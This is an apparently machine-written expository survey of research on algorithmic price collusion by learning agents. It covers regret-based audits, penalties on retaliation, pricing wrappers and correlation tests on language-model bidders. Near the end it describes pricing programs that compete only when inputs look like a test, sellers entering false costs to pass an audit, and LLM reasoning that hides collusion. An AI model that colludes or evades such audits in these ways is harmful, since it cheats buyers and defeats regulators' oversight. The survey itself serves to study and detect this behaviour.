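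Averaging over time makes the cap weaker. If the cap of 7 applies only to the average over two weeks, two sellers with a cost of 2 can each charge 8 one week and 6 the next. They could then comply with the rule and still collude half the time, earning 27 a week on average, compared with 24 under competition.

The existing guarantees for learning under a shared limit do not cover sellers like these. Ding and colleagues prove that with their Lagrangian algorithm, players' total excess over the limit grows no faster than the square root of the number of games, up to constant factors, so the average excess per game shrinks as they keep playing. But the proof applies to two players with exactly opposite interests, whereas both sellers gain from a high price.

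Li and Azizan let agents update their policies one at a time, because each update changes what the others may do. They prove that this leads to a generalised Nash equilibrium in a simplified setting where the agents share one reward. Unlike the sellers, these agents have no reason to care which of them yields.

### Training against a hyperproperty

A rule against threats is a hyperproperty because checking it requires comparing one run with another. Hsu and colleagues designed HypRL to train agents on such requirements. In one of their examples, a firefighter and a medic move around a grid. For every route the firefighter takes, there must be a route for the medic that reaches all the victims, stays within two cells of the firefighter, and enters a burning cell only after the firefighter has put out the fire.

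HypRL turns this into a reward in two steps. It first replaces "there must be a route" with a function that chooses the medic's route in response to the firefighter's. It then converts each condition into a number that shows by how much the agents meet or miss it. For example, "always less than 3 cells apart" is scored as 3 minus the distance at each moment, and the lowest score over time counts. If the distances are 1, 2 and 4, the scores are 2, 1 and −1, so the condition gets −1. When several conditions apply, the lowest of their scores counts. An ordinary learning algorithm can then use the result as its reward.

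Hsu and colleagues tested HypRL on four kinds of problem: the firefighting task, two agents crossing a grid without colliding, a treasure hunt with a time limit, and a mathematical puzzle about matching dominoes. In the smallest firefighting task, agents trained with HypRL completed the rescue in about 144 steps, compared with 787 for agents trained on a hand-designed reward. On the collision task, they compared HypRL with a shield, which is software that blocks unsafe moves. HypRL needed fewer steps on three of four maps, but its agents still collided on two maps, averaging 0.25 and 0.53 collisions. The shield prevented every collision, whereas a higher reward only makes violations less likely.

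The agents in these experiments worked together, but each seller wants to maximise its own profit. A regulator could still require sellers to train on a similar score. The training could give two copies of a pricing program different rival prices, 8 and 6, and subtract the difference between their next prices from the reward. The permanent threat would incur a penalty of 2, but so would matching a cheaper rival in ordinary competition. The training would therefore discourage price competition along with the threat.

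## Can agents be limited to learning methods that do not collude?

A penalty on every reaction to a rival's price also discourages honest price cuts. A designer could instead restrict how a pricing program learns, without restricting its prices or reactions. Some learning methods provably lead to competitive prices when every seller uses them. Researchers usually describe such methods in terms of regret, which is how much more a program could have earned by acting differently in past rounds.

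### Two measures of regret

Best-in-hindsight regret compares what a seller earned with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* defines it:

best-in-hindsight regret = (earnings from the best single price − actual earnings) / number of rounds

The calculation assumes the rival's prices would have stayed the same. When the two sellers with a cost of 2 both charge 8, each earns 30 a week. If one had always charged 6 while the other still charged 8, it would have earned 36, so its regret is 6 a week. In reality, the rival might have responded with a price war, and the cut would then have been a mistake. Regret doesn't account for this, which makes it useful against collusion, because a seller that keeps its price high for fear of retaliation has high regret even if the fear is sensible.

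A no-regret method's average regret shrinks to zero over time, whatever the rival does. One example is exponential weights, which chooses prices at random but favors those that would have earned more so far. With 15 prices, its expected average regret after 10,000 rounds is at most about 3% of the highest profit possible in a round. To use it, a seller must know what every price would have earned, including those it didn't charge.

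Calibrated regret is more demanding because it examines each price separately. It measures how much the seller would have gained by replacing a price with another one wherever it used it:

calibrated regret = (earnings after the best replacement for each price − actual earnings) / number of rounds

In the two-price market, the two measures give the same result, because the only replacement that helps is charging 6 instead of 8, and doing so every time is the same as always charging 6.

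A third price can separate them. Suppose each seller may also charge 12, and one seller's weekly profits are:

| Its own price | Rival charges 6 | Rival charges 8 | Rival charges 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 24 | 36 | 40 |
| **8** | 12 | 30 | 48 |
| **12** | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The one-shot equilibrium is still for both to charge 6. Suppose that both instead alternate together, charging 12 one week and 6 the next. Each earns an average of 32 a week. Against the same rival, a constant price of 6 would have earned the same average, while 8 would have averaged 30 and 12 only 20. Best-in-hindsight regret is therefore zero. But a seller that replaced only its 12s with 8s would have earned 48 instead of 40 every other week, so its calibrated regret is 4 a week.

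*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that sellers with low best-in-hindsight regret can collude in a more standard market too. The two sellers have no costs, every customer buys from one of them, and the one-shot equilibrium price is 2. Both sellers usually charge the same price above 2, and in occasional rounds they both charge a much higher one. For example, they can charge 3 in seven rounds out of eight and 21 in the eighth. Each seller then averages about 2.6 a round, compared with 1 under competition. The best single price, about 18, would average only about 2.1 because it would sell almost nothing when the rival charged 3, so neither seller has any regret.

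Nisan and Zerah ran two common no-regret methods, including exponential weights, for a million rounds in Calvano and colleagues' market, and prices settled at the competitive level. Something other than low regret must therefore have caused the collusion in the counterexample.

### Agents that abandon losing prices

Nisan and Zerah identify a property, domination avoidance, that does rule out collusion in this kind of market. They call an action empirically dominated if one particular alternative has beaten it in almost every round so far, and δ-dominated if that alternative has beaten it in all but at most a share δ of the rounds. (This δ is not the discount factor.) A domination-avoiding agent almost never uses such actions in the long run. For any small share of rounds ε, there must be some δ above zero such that the agent eventually plays δ-dominated actions in no more than ε of all rounds.

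This requirement is mild because it applies only to prices that nearly always do worse than the same alternative. It does not cover a price that is worse on average but often does better.

In the three-price market, a price of 12 earns less than 8 whatever the rival charges, so both sellers abandon it. They keep 8 at first because it earns more than 6 against a rival charging 12. But once both sellers rarely charge 12, a price of 6 earns more than 8 in nearly every round, so they abandon 8 too and charge only 6. The sellers who alternated between 12 and 6 could not have continued for long, because 8 would have earned more than 12 every week.

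Nisan and Zerah prove that if repeated elimination of this kind removes an action, the share of rounds in which domination-avoiding agents play it falls to zero. This holds for any number of such agents and any game with finitely many actions. In the standard two-seller market, elimination removes every price more than two grid steps from the one-shot equilibrium. With Calvano and colleagues' 15 prices, sellers should therefore almost always charge about 1.55 or less, while a monopolist would charge 1.92.

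The property covers a wide range of methods:

- fictitious play, which chooses the best price against the mix of prices the rival has charged so far
- mean-based methods, which rarely use a price whose average profit has fallen behind, including exponential weights with a constant learning rate
- exponential weights with a learning rate that declines over time, which is not mean-based
- every method that drives calibrated regret to zero
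- versions of these methods that run a separate copy for each of a limited number of situations, such as each price the rival might have charged last

Methods that eliminate calibrated regret qualify because a seller has such regret if it keeps using a price that another price almost always beats, since it could have gained by switching. These methods are also fairly easy to obtain. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a known procedure for converting any method that eliminates best-in-hindsight regret into one that eliminates calibrated regret.

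### Why Q-learning escapes

Unlike domination-avoiding agents, Q-learning programs take later profits into account. Their memory of the last prices does not by itself explain their collusion, because domination-avoiding agents can have memory too, as the last item on the list shows.

A Q-learning seller can therefore keep charging 8 even though 6 would have earned more in every week so far, whereas a domination-avoiding seller would stop charging 8. Nisan and Zerah compare stopping to failing the "Marshmallow test", in which a child can earn a second treat by not eating the first. They call this short-sightedness the main limitation of their result, since "sufficiently clever" agents will look ahead and may collude.

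Training agents to ignore future profits can greatly lower the prices they charge. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained a small language model to set prices against a scripted rival that undercut it, then paired the model with a copy of itself. In one run where training took later profits into account, the pair charged slightly more than the monopoly price. When training counted only immediate profit, they charged almost exactly the one-shot equilibrium price.

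However, shortsightedness alone is not enough. Tran and Yu also simulated a financial market in which traders with private information earn more if they all hold back their orders. Q-learning traders with foresight went 86% of the way from competition to a full cartel, but those without foresight held back even more than a cartel would. Random noise had made large orders look unprofitable, and the programs stopped trying them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes earlier research that found a similar problem in pricing. Programs that learned only from the prices they charged stayed close to monopoly prices, while programs that also updated their estimates for the other prices became competitive. A designer would therefore have to require a method with a proven guarantee, not just a low weight on the future.

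### When only one seller follows the rule

Nisan and Zerah's guarantee requires every seller to use a suitable method. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when only one does. In its simplest market, sellers have no costs, buyers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets all the customers, so competition would push the price close to zero. One seller, the learner, uses any no-regret method, even one that eliminates calibrated regret. The other, the optimiser, looks for the strategy that earns it the most against the learner.

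Suppose the optimiser picks a random price between 0 and 1 every round. If the learner charges *p*, it makes a sale whenever the optimiser's price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. Its average profit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is ½, so the learner settles on that price and earns ¼ per round. The optimiser sells whenever its price is below ½, and earns ⅛ per round on average. Buyers pay ⅜ on average.

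Neither seller threatens the other, because the optimiser's prices do not depend on anything the learner does, and the learner simply chooses its best response to them. Yet both earn far more than they would under competition. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated the optimiser's best fixed mix of random prices for markets with up to 200 possible prices. With that mix, the average price was about 74% of the monopoly price, and the two sellers earned about the same.

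If the learner eliminates calibrated regret, the two methods form an equilibrium in the choice of algorithms, because neither firm could gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other algorithm. This suggests that prices can be high even when neither firm makes threats and both maximise profit. A regulator that banned threats and checked that both firms were pursuing their own interests would find nothing wrong.

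The optimiser would violate a limit on regret, though. While the learner charged ½, the optimiser earned ⅛ per round but could have earned almost ½ by charging slightly less than the learner. Its regret is therefore about ⅜ on either measure. In practice the learner would have lowered its own price in response, but regret is calculated with the learner's prices held fixed. So the limit has to apply to every seller. If one firm adopts it voluntarily, its rival has a good reason not to.

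Even when every seller complies, the proofs do not guarantee that prices will become competitive soon. Nisan and Zerah's theorem does not limit how long this takes. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two mean-based sellers become competitive in the market they study. With 20 possible prices, their upper limit on the time this takes includes a 79-digit factor, though simulated sellers learn much faster than that.

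### Penalising the response to a price cut

A designer may want to keep foresight and remove only the threat. CURB, which Karthik Sivachandran and Rohan Paleja propose in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, does this by adding a penalty to ordinary Q-learning. The penalty grows with the difference between how a seller behaves after its rival has defected, for instance by cutting its price, and how it behaves after the rival has cooperated. They measure this difference by the total variation distance:

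total variation distance = ½ × the sum, over all prices, of |probability after defection − probability after cooperation|

The distance is 0 if the seller behaves the same way in both cases and 1 if it never charges the same price in both. A seller with the permanent threat always charges 6 after a cut and 8 otherwise, so its distance is 1. If a seller charges 6 with probability 0.7 after a cut and 0.2 after cooperation, and otherwise charges 8, its distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. During training, each seller receives:

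reward = profit − λ × total variation distance

The main theorem concerns equilibria in which the sellers follow an agreed path and switch to a punishment path if one departs from it. If λ is large enough and training settles on such an equilibrium, no punishment remains in it. The proof assumes two sellers, finitely many actions, a deterministic agreed path, policies that do not change over time, and a test that rarely mistakes cooperation for defection or the reverse.

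The two sellers with the permanent threat show how large λ must be, assuming the test makes no mistakes. Punishment costs the cutter 6 a week, and weekly profits run from 12 to 36, a range of 24, so the threat must produce a distance of at least 6/24 = 0.25. The theorem then requires λ to be above 24/0.25 = 96. A seller with the permanent threat would lose more than 96 a week from its reward, and because it can never earn more than 36, it always does better by giving up the threat.

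The theorem's formula would require a λ of about 1 or more in Calvano and colleagues' price-setting market, but much smaller penalties worked in the experiments. The guarantee does not cover those successful runs. With profits scaled so that each seller's monopoly profit was 1, a λ of 0.2 reduced the profit-based collusion index from 0.88 to 0.003, while a λ of 0.05 had almost no effect. With three sellers, 0.2 reduced collusion only partly, and 0.5 brought it close to zero. Sivachandran and Paleja also tested a market where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, and a λ of 0.5 reduced the index to zero. The method also worked when neural networks replaced the Q-learning tables.

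Two sellers can avoid the penalty by always charging the monopoly price, whatever the other does, which the theorem does not rule out. CURB therefore adds a step called belief injection. Every 100 rounds, each program receives five invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and suffers no retaliation. Belief injection has no theoretical guarantee, but with λ at 0.2, combining it with the penalty brought the index close to zero. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and belief injection alone did very little.

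### Did CURB remove a real threat?

Sivachandran and Paleja assume that Q-learning programs collude by punishing each other, and they acknowledge that this is a modelling assumption. The audit in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* gives good reason to doubt it, because in nearly every pair at least one seller could have profited by departing from the high price. Those pairs were not in the kind of equilibrium the theorem describes, so the theorem does not apply to them.

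Tran and Yu's results are compatible with the audit's, although the two seem to conflict. In Tran and Yu's tests, Q-learning sellers responded to a rival's price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the rival lost money, so Tran and Yu classify the response as punishment. But they forced the rival to cut its price for only one round, and the audit also found one-round cuts unprofitable in most pairs.

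Some of CURB's claims still hold. A genuine threat must leave a measurable difference in behavior. This is a mathematical result and does not depend on how Q-learning works. Prices in the experiments fell, whatever the reason. And after training with the penalty alone, a seller no longer followed when the researchers forced its rival to cut its price.

The claim that prices fell *because* a threat disappeared is weaker. According to the audit, high prices last because sellers never try the departures that would be profitable. Belief injection gives sellers invented experiences of profitable price cuts, so it may lower prices by filling this gap in their experience. The penalty could still be necessary, because without it the rival would react to real cuts and the seller would learn that the invented experiences were wrong. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

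Prices can also be high without any response for CURB to penalise. Tran and Yu trained a language model against a rival that copied the model's last price. When the model was then paired with a copy of itself, it earned almost the full monopoly profit, yet neither copy reacted when the other cut its price. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) found that Q-learning sellers reached higher prices when they kept facing the same rival, even when they could not see that rival's prices. In both cases the sellers would have had a total variation distance of about zero.

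### What the limits would cost

In the price-setting experiments, CURB treated a price as a defection if it was below the median of the rival's recent prices. That rule does not distinguish punishment from an ordinary competitive response. Tran and Yu calculate that even a seller that maximizes only current profit lowers its price by 29 to 44 cents when its rival cuts by a dollar. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* reports that such ordinary responses make up a third to a half of what a simple test counts as punishment, even when the seller can see the cut.

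CURB does not penalise sellers that always charge the one-shot equilibrium price, but it would penalise one that matched a cheaper rival's price. Subtracting the honest part of the response would be fairer, but that requires knowing the costs and demand. Sivachandran and Paleja point out that a designer can choose what counts as defection, and so target only coordination that harms outsiders, though the designer would still have to define that harm in advance.

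Banning all dependence between sellers would go too far. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, study agents that eliminate calibrated regret. If such an agent outperforms every fixed action, its choices must have reflected useful information about what the others were doing. They prove that, against a broad class of opponents, there are games in which this is unavoidable. They therefore criticise laws that try to suppress every implicit exchange between algorithms, naming California's and New York's as examples. However, the proof relies on specially constructed games, and the problem may be small in a simple market where sellers settle near the one-shot equilibrium.

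A ban on foresight would rule out some ordinary business decisions. A new café might sell coffee cheaply for a month to win regular customers. On almost any single day, the low price would earn less than a higher one, so a domination-avoiding program would drop it before the regulars arrived. The loss could be greater outside markets. Nisan and Zerah note that cooperation is desirable among self-driving vehicles and in systems that route network traffic or share resources. Rivals who keep the peace by answering restraint with restraint also need to look ahead.

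These limits therefore best suit programs with one narrow job, such as setting prices in a market where today's price has little effect on tomorrow's demand. An operator can build such a program around one of the methods on Nisan and Zerah's list. Language models are harder to restrict because they have learned about price wars before they enter the market. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 sellers barely lowered their prices when told to prefer earlier profit.

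## How can an auditor test whether a seller is competing?

A regulator who restricts sellers to certain learning methods has to find out what software each seller runs. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing the results instead. Under their scheme, a seller may use any program as long as the seller's records show low calibrated regret, meaning it could not have earned much more by systematically replacing one of its prices with another.

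### From the seller's log to a verdict

The two sellers each have a cost of 2 and can charge 8 or 6. One has charged 8 in most of the past 100 weeks. The other has charged 8 every week, ignoring its rival's occasional cuts, but would respond to a lasting cut with a price war.

The seller has to keep a log. Each week its program assigns a probability to every price and draws a price at those odds, and the seller records the probabilities, the price drawn and the number of units sold. Suppose the program always assigns a probability of 0.9 to a price of 8 and 0.1 to a price of 6. Over 100 weeks, the log would show about 90 weeks at 8, with 5 units sold in each, and about 10 weeks at 6, with 9 units sold in each. Hartline and colleagues note that the seller could use cryptography to prove that it drew its prices at these odds.

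The auditor uses the log to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge:

estimated sales at a price = units sold / probability of that price, in weeks when the seller charged it, and 0 in all other weeks

For a price of 6, the estimate is 9 / 0.1 = 90 in ten of the weeks and 0 in the other ninety. Both figures are far off for any single week, but they average 9 a week, which is what the seller would have sold at 6 against a rival charging 8. Dividing by the probability of 0.1 counts each week at 6 ten times, which makes up for the weeks when the program could have drawn that price but didn't.

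The next step is to calculate the regret. This requires the seller's cost, which the auditor may not know, so the auditor repeats the calculation for every cost that the regulator considers possible. For each one, the auditor finds the best replacement for each price and adds up the gains:

| Assumed cost | Gain from replacing 8 with 6 | Gain from replacing 6 with 8 | Calibrated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
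| 2 | 6, in 90% of weeks | None | 5.4 a week |
| 2.5 | 4, in 90% of weeks | None | 3.6 a week |
| 3.5 | None | None | 0 |
| 4 | None | 2, in 10% of weeks | 0.2 a week |

The auditor then picks the cost that gives the lowest regret, adds a margin of error to that regret, and compares the total with a limit of twice the target regret. If the target is 1 a week and the regulator knows the cost is between 1.5 and 2.5, the lowest regret is 3.6, which is above the limit of 2, so the seller fails. With enough data, the test will very probably pass a seller whose true regret is below the target and fail one whose regret is more than twice the target even at the most favorable cost.

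### Why caution looks like lost profit

The estimate of 9 units at a price of 6 comes from weeks when the rival charged 8, so it doesn't account for the price war that a lasting cut would have started. A seller that stays at 8 to avoid that war therefore appears to be passing up 6 a week.

A different measure, policy regret, does account for rivals' reactions. Hartline and colleagues reject it because sellers who minimise it can settle on high prices that are not their best choice in any single round.

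Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set its prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. The audit amounts to such an order. A seller can obey it, unlike a vague instruction to compete, because known learning methods drive calibrated regret towards zero whatever the rivals do.

A seller that fails the audit has not necessarily colluded. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* considers two sellers that charge the same high price, one deliberately, so that others will follow, and the other out of ignorance. Both would fail, and an auditor could not tell from their prices which was which. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good learning methods are easy to obtain, so a firm that wants to make money has little reason to use a program that keeps making the same mistake. Their argument is less convincing when a low price today brings in customers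 later. A café that sells cheap coffee for a month to win regulars would show high regret, although it is neither colluding nor making a mistake.

### One seller and one run

The auditor needs only the log of the seller under audit. Rivals' prices affect how many units that seller sold, but the auditor doesn't have to observe those prices or work out the rivals' strategies. Auditing each seller separately avoids the problem with a rule like "prices in this town shall not be supracompetitive", under which each petrol station can blame the other. A station can charge a high price and pass, but only if that was its best choice given what the other charged.

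If every seller's regret shrinks to zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game, in which prices may move together but no seller could gain by changing its own price while the others kept theirs. In the two-seller market, both sellers charge 6 in this equilibrium.

The audit is designed to allow prices to move together. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, so they can all charge more on a Tuesday without colluding. The audit therefore judges each price separately. A hotel passes if its Tuesday price was a good choice for the days when it charged that price and its Sunday price was a good choice for the other days.

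The verdict applies only to one run of the program. In a follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) imagine a seller whose software secretly tosses a coin before the first round to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the competitive program runs, the log shows low regret and the seller passes. They prove that no test based only on logs can reliably estimate the average regret across both outcomes, because the log contains no trace of the program that didn't run.

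Passing therefore doesn't guarantee that a seller will compete next year, so sellers would have to keep passing the test. But the log comes from the real market, with the seller's real competitors. The Q-learning programs that priced almost competitively against scripted opponents and collusively with their training partners would have misled an inspector who tested them one at a time before release, but their market logs would have recorded how they priced there.

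### How much data the audit needs

Hartline and colleagues prove that the following number of rounds is enough:

rounds = 2 × ln(2k² / α) × (k × top revenue / target regret)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, α is the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict, and π is the lowest probability the program gives to any price. Top revenue is the highest price multiplied by the most the seller could sell in a round, which is 8 × 9 = 72 in the two-seller market. With a target regret of 1, a 5% chance of error and a π of 0.1, the formula gives about 25 million rounds. That would take almost half a million years for a seller that sets one price a week, or about ten months for one that sets a price every second.

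Proofs of this kind often demand far more data than a method needs in practice, but here the same quantities determine the margin of error that the auditor adds to the estimate, so even a seller with zero regret would fail with less than a quarter of the required data. Hartline and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

The experiments also cost an honest seller money. When its rival charges 6, the seller earns 24 a week by charging 6 but only 12 by charging 8. Trying 8 with probability 0.1 therefore costs it 1.2 a week on average, which is already above the target. Halving that probability lowers the cost to 0.6 a week, but the formula then requires about 93 million rounds. The regulator could raise the target, but a limit loose enough to tolerate noise from honest sellers can also let through bidders whose bids depend on one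 another, according to *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026).

### Prices that the seller never tries

The original audit works only if the program gives every price some chance in every round. Many honest sellers don't do this. A shop may always prefer 2.99 to 3.00, or avoid the number 13. The 2025 version lets sellers leave prices out, but the auditor makes the least favorable assumption about how much those prices would have sold. People don't buy more when a price goes up, so the auditor assumes that a price with no chance in a given round would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller might have charged. If there was no such lower price, the auditor assumes the highest sales possible.

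This makes little difference for the shop. The auditor assumes that the shop would have sold as many units at 3.00 as at 2.99, so its regret rises by at most a cent per unit. But leaving out a price much higher than the others can make an honest seller fail. For example, a seller with a cost of 2 per unit might always charge 6, sell 6 units a week and never try 8. The auditor assumes that it would still have sold 6 units at 8, for a profit of 36 instead of 24. The seller fails because its worst-case regret is 12 a week, even though it would have sold only 2 units at 8 and earned 12.

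This puts the burden of proof on the seller, which Hartline and colleagues prove is unavoidable. Any test that reliably catches sellers with lasting regret has to assume at least this much about prices a seller never tried, because a seller with lasting regret could have produced the same log.

The 2025 paper also considers sellers that kept no record of their probabilities. An auditor can estimate those probabilities from how often each price appears within a short period, if the program changes its behavior slowly. How to check from the log that the program changes slowly is still an open question.

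### Why the weaker measure is not enough

An audit of best-in-hindsight regret, which compares the seller's earnings only with those from the best single price, would be simpler but would miss some collusion. In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Competition would lead to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. But the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also its rival's price.

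The first seller could not have earned more by charging a single price throughout, because any single price would have lost either the poorer buyers or much of the profit from the richer ones. The seller's best-in-hindsight regret is therefore zero or less. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive.

That seller had private information about its customers, but the 2025 paper proves that the weaker measure can fail even when no seller has any. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller can lead any rival that uses a mean-based method, such as exponential weights with a constant learning rate, into high prices. Both charge more than the competitive price in a fixed share of rounds and earn more than they could in any correlated equilibrium. Their best-in-hindsight regret still shrinks to zero, so an audit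 of the weaker measure would pass both sellers. This outcome could not happen if both had to eliminate calibrated regret.

### A high price can look like a high cost

The most serious objection to the audit is that its result depends on what the regulator assumes about the seller's cost. The seller that mostly charges 8 fails at its true cost of 2, but it has almost no regret at an assumed cost of 4, so it passes if the regulator considers 4 possible. More data would not help, because an honest seller whose cost really is 4 could produce the same log.

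In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues tested whether ordinary software would reach this position without anyone lying about costs. They simulated the same market with two Q-learning sellers, which had costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and no memory of past prices. Each seller chose among 19 prices and experimented 1% of the time. Each of the 100 runs lasted a million rounds, and most ended with prices of 0.60 and 0.65 instead of 0.50 and 0.55.

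At its true cost of 0.1, the first seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012 a round. If the auditor assumed a cost of 0.3, this fell to about 0.003. If the limit on regret were 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor thought the cost might be as high as 0.3. Knowing exactly what the seller would have sold at every price made little difference. The regret was then lowest at an assumed cost of 0.25, where it was still far lower than at the true cost.

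These comparisons leave out the margin of error. If it were included, the seller would have failed at any assumed cost, but a perfectly competitive seller would have failed too, because the formula requires more than a trillion rounds for a limit that strict.

Hartline and colleagues reply that the regulator should investigate which costs are plausible in the industry. They combine a flat rule that every seller must pass the audit with a case-by-case inquiry into costs. They also suggest that when a platform such as Airbnb supplies the pricing software, the regulator could require the software to log the cost each seller enters. These records would have caught the simulated sellers, which used their true costs. They would not catch a seller that enters a false cost, but Hartline and colleagues regard that as a problem regulators already face with human sellers.

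The reply is reasonable where costs are easy to establish. For example, a regulator can look up the wholesale price of petrol. But the audit also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same throughout, and wholesale petrol prices change all the time. The cost of one more sale is much harder to establish for a hotel room or a software subscription. In those cases, the regulator would have to settle much the same question about costs that makes price caps difficult, although an error in the range may matter less than an error in a cap.

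### Looking inside the program

Even a regulator who can read a pricing program's code will often not find the pricing rule there if the program learns, as Harrington concedes in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion*. The code of a Q-learning program, for instance, contains only the instructions for updating the table. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* points out that nobody who read those instructions would find any intent to collude. Inspecting code also requires expensive experts and can expose trade secrets.

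The regulator could also publish a formal definition of collusive behavior and require sellers to submit a computer-checkable proof that their programs never engage in it. But nobody has yet found a reliable enough definition.

Language models give an explanation with each price, but Lee and Park (2026) found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that reading a pricing agent's stated reasoning does not reliably reveal collusion.

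Running the program on test inputs doesn't require understanding its code, but the 2024 paper gives several reasons to doubt the results. A pricing program may take in so much market information that an inspector can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and may miss the ones that matter. The seller may also hide the bad behavior. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them, and a pricing program could similarly compete only when its inputs looked artificial. Auditing market logs is much less vulnerable to this trick, because a program that competed whenever it might be audited would have to compete all the time.

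### Enforcing low regret with a wrapper

The economists Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner proposed a way to prevent high regret instead of detecting it afterwards. As Hartline and colleagues explain, each seller would have to attach a "pricing wrapper" to its program, so that together they satisfy a limit on regret. The wrapper takes the program's recommended price and uses past sales to estimate whether other prices would have earned more. It follows the recommendation if that has been the most profitable choice and otherwise gradually overrides it. If a program kept recommending 8 to a seller with a cost of 2, the wrapper would end up charging 6.

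The regulator would not have to understand or approve the program inside the wrapper. Competitive sellers would lose little, because the wrapper would mostly leave their prices unchanged. But the wrapper needs the seller's cost to calculate profits, so a seller could keep its price high by entering a false cost. The wrapper also has to test other prices to measure their profits, and its guarantee holds only in the long run. Like the audit, it takes only immediate profit into account.

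### Testing frozen policies for profitable departures

The regret audit and the wrapper both hold the rival's *prices* fixed. An auditor who can query frozen copies of the programs can instead hold the rival's *policy* fixed and calculate the most that a seller could earn against it, including the effect of any retaliation. The two calculations can give opposite verdicts on the same seller. For patient sellers with a cost of 2, the results are:

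| What both sellers do | Regret | Gain from the best plan against the rival's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 8, with the permanent threat | 6 a week | None |
| Charge 8 whatever happens | 6 a week | 6 a week |
| Charge 6 whatever happens | 0 | None |

An auditor who looks only for profitable departures cannot tell a working cartel (first row) from honest competition (last row), because neither has any. The regret audit separates those two, but it does not separate a working cartel from high prices that persist only because the sellers have learned badly (second row). An auditor who uses both calculations can tell all three cases apart.

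Most of the Q-learning pairs in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* are closer to the second row than the first, because at least one seller in nearly every pair could have profited from such a plan.

The researchers could calculate the exact best plan because a frozen rival in that market can face only 225 situations. A program that reacts to hundreds of changing inputs can face far too many situations to list, so an auditor would have to search for a profitable plan and might miss one. The calculation also requires the seller's cost and the demand for its product, so the unknown-cost problem remains.

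The maps of policies that Eschenbaum and Meylahn study need neither, since they record only which situation leads to which. The two researchers trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' market, with different weights on future profit, to see whether learned policies show the same bottlenecks as the collusive equilibria of their own three-price market.

Three features of the maps were related to how collusive the profits were: how many routes passed through the busiest state, how few situations led directly to the usual prices, and how long the average route was. The correlations ranged in strength from 0.57 to 0.67, so each feature explains less than half of the variation in collusion. A regulator could use the maps to decide whose costs to investigate first, but they are too imprecise to convict anyone.

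## What shows up only when agents are compared with one another?

Suppose two bidders compete in a series of auctions in which the higher bid wins and the seller receives that amount. In each auction, each bidder picks a bid uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The seller receives 2/3 on average if the two bids are independent, but only 1/2 if they are always identical.

Each bidder's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in no particular order, whether the bidders act independently or their bids coincide. A test that uses only one bidder's bids therefore can't tell the two cases apart, however many bids it has. If it wrongly flags 5% of independent bidders, it will also flag 5% of bidders whose bids coincide. Xin Xu and colleagues prove this in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* for bidders in general, as long as each one's own pattern of bids stays the same.

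A list that also showed wins would reveal more, because independent bidders win more often when they bid higher, while bidders who always tie win half the time whatever they bid. The regret audit uses sales as well as prices, so the proof does not cover it, but in simulations by Xu and colleagues, ordinary noise in honest bids kept that audit from detecting the dependence too.

### Honest bidders also move together

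An auditor who has everyone's bids can calculate their correlation, which is 0 for unrelated bids and 1 for bids that move in perfect step. But honest competitors' bids are also correlated, because they all bid more when the prize is worth more. The auditor therefore has to predict each bid from public information first, then correlate only the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted bids.

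Xu and colleagues tried this on language models that bid for simulated orders. They gave each of 20 models, from 19 developers, three prompts. When the auditor's predictions used all six features of an order, the average residual correlation was 0.053 for pairs of copies of the same model and 0.0001 for pairs of different models. With only two of the features, the auditor would have found 0.110 and 0.023, because some of the agents' common reactions to the orders would have counted as dependence.

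A correlation of 0.053 is small, since one agent's residual would explain only about 0.3% of the variation in the other's. The correlation ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 across developers, and many of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. It also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The 0.053 comes from a low temperature of 0.3, and the correlation disappeared at 1.0. A regulator could require a higher temperature, but the bids would become more erratic.

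Detecting even much stronger dependence can be difficult in a real market. On the Ethereum blockchain, firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have theirs added next. Xu and colleagues analysed 77,684 bids by 39 builders over 24 days. In this market, the correlation threshold needed to flag no more than 5% of honest pairs was between 0.50 and 0.81.

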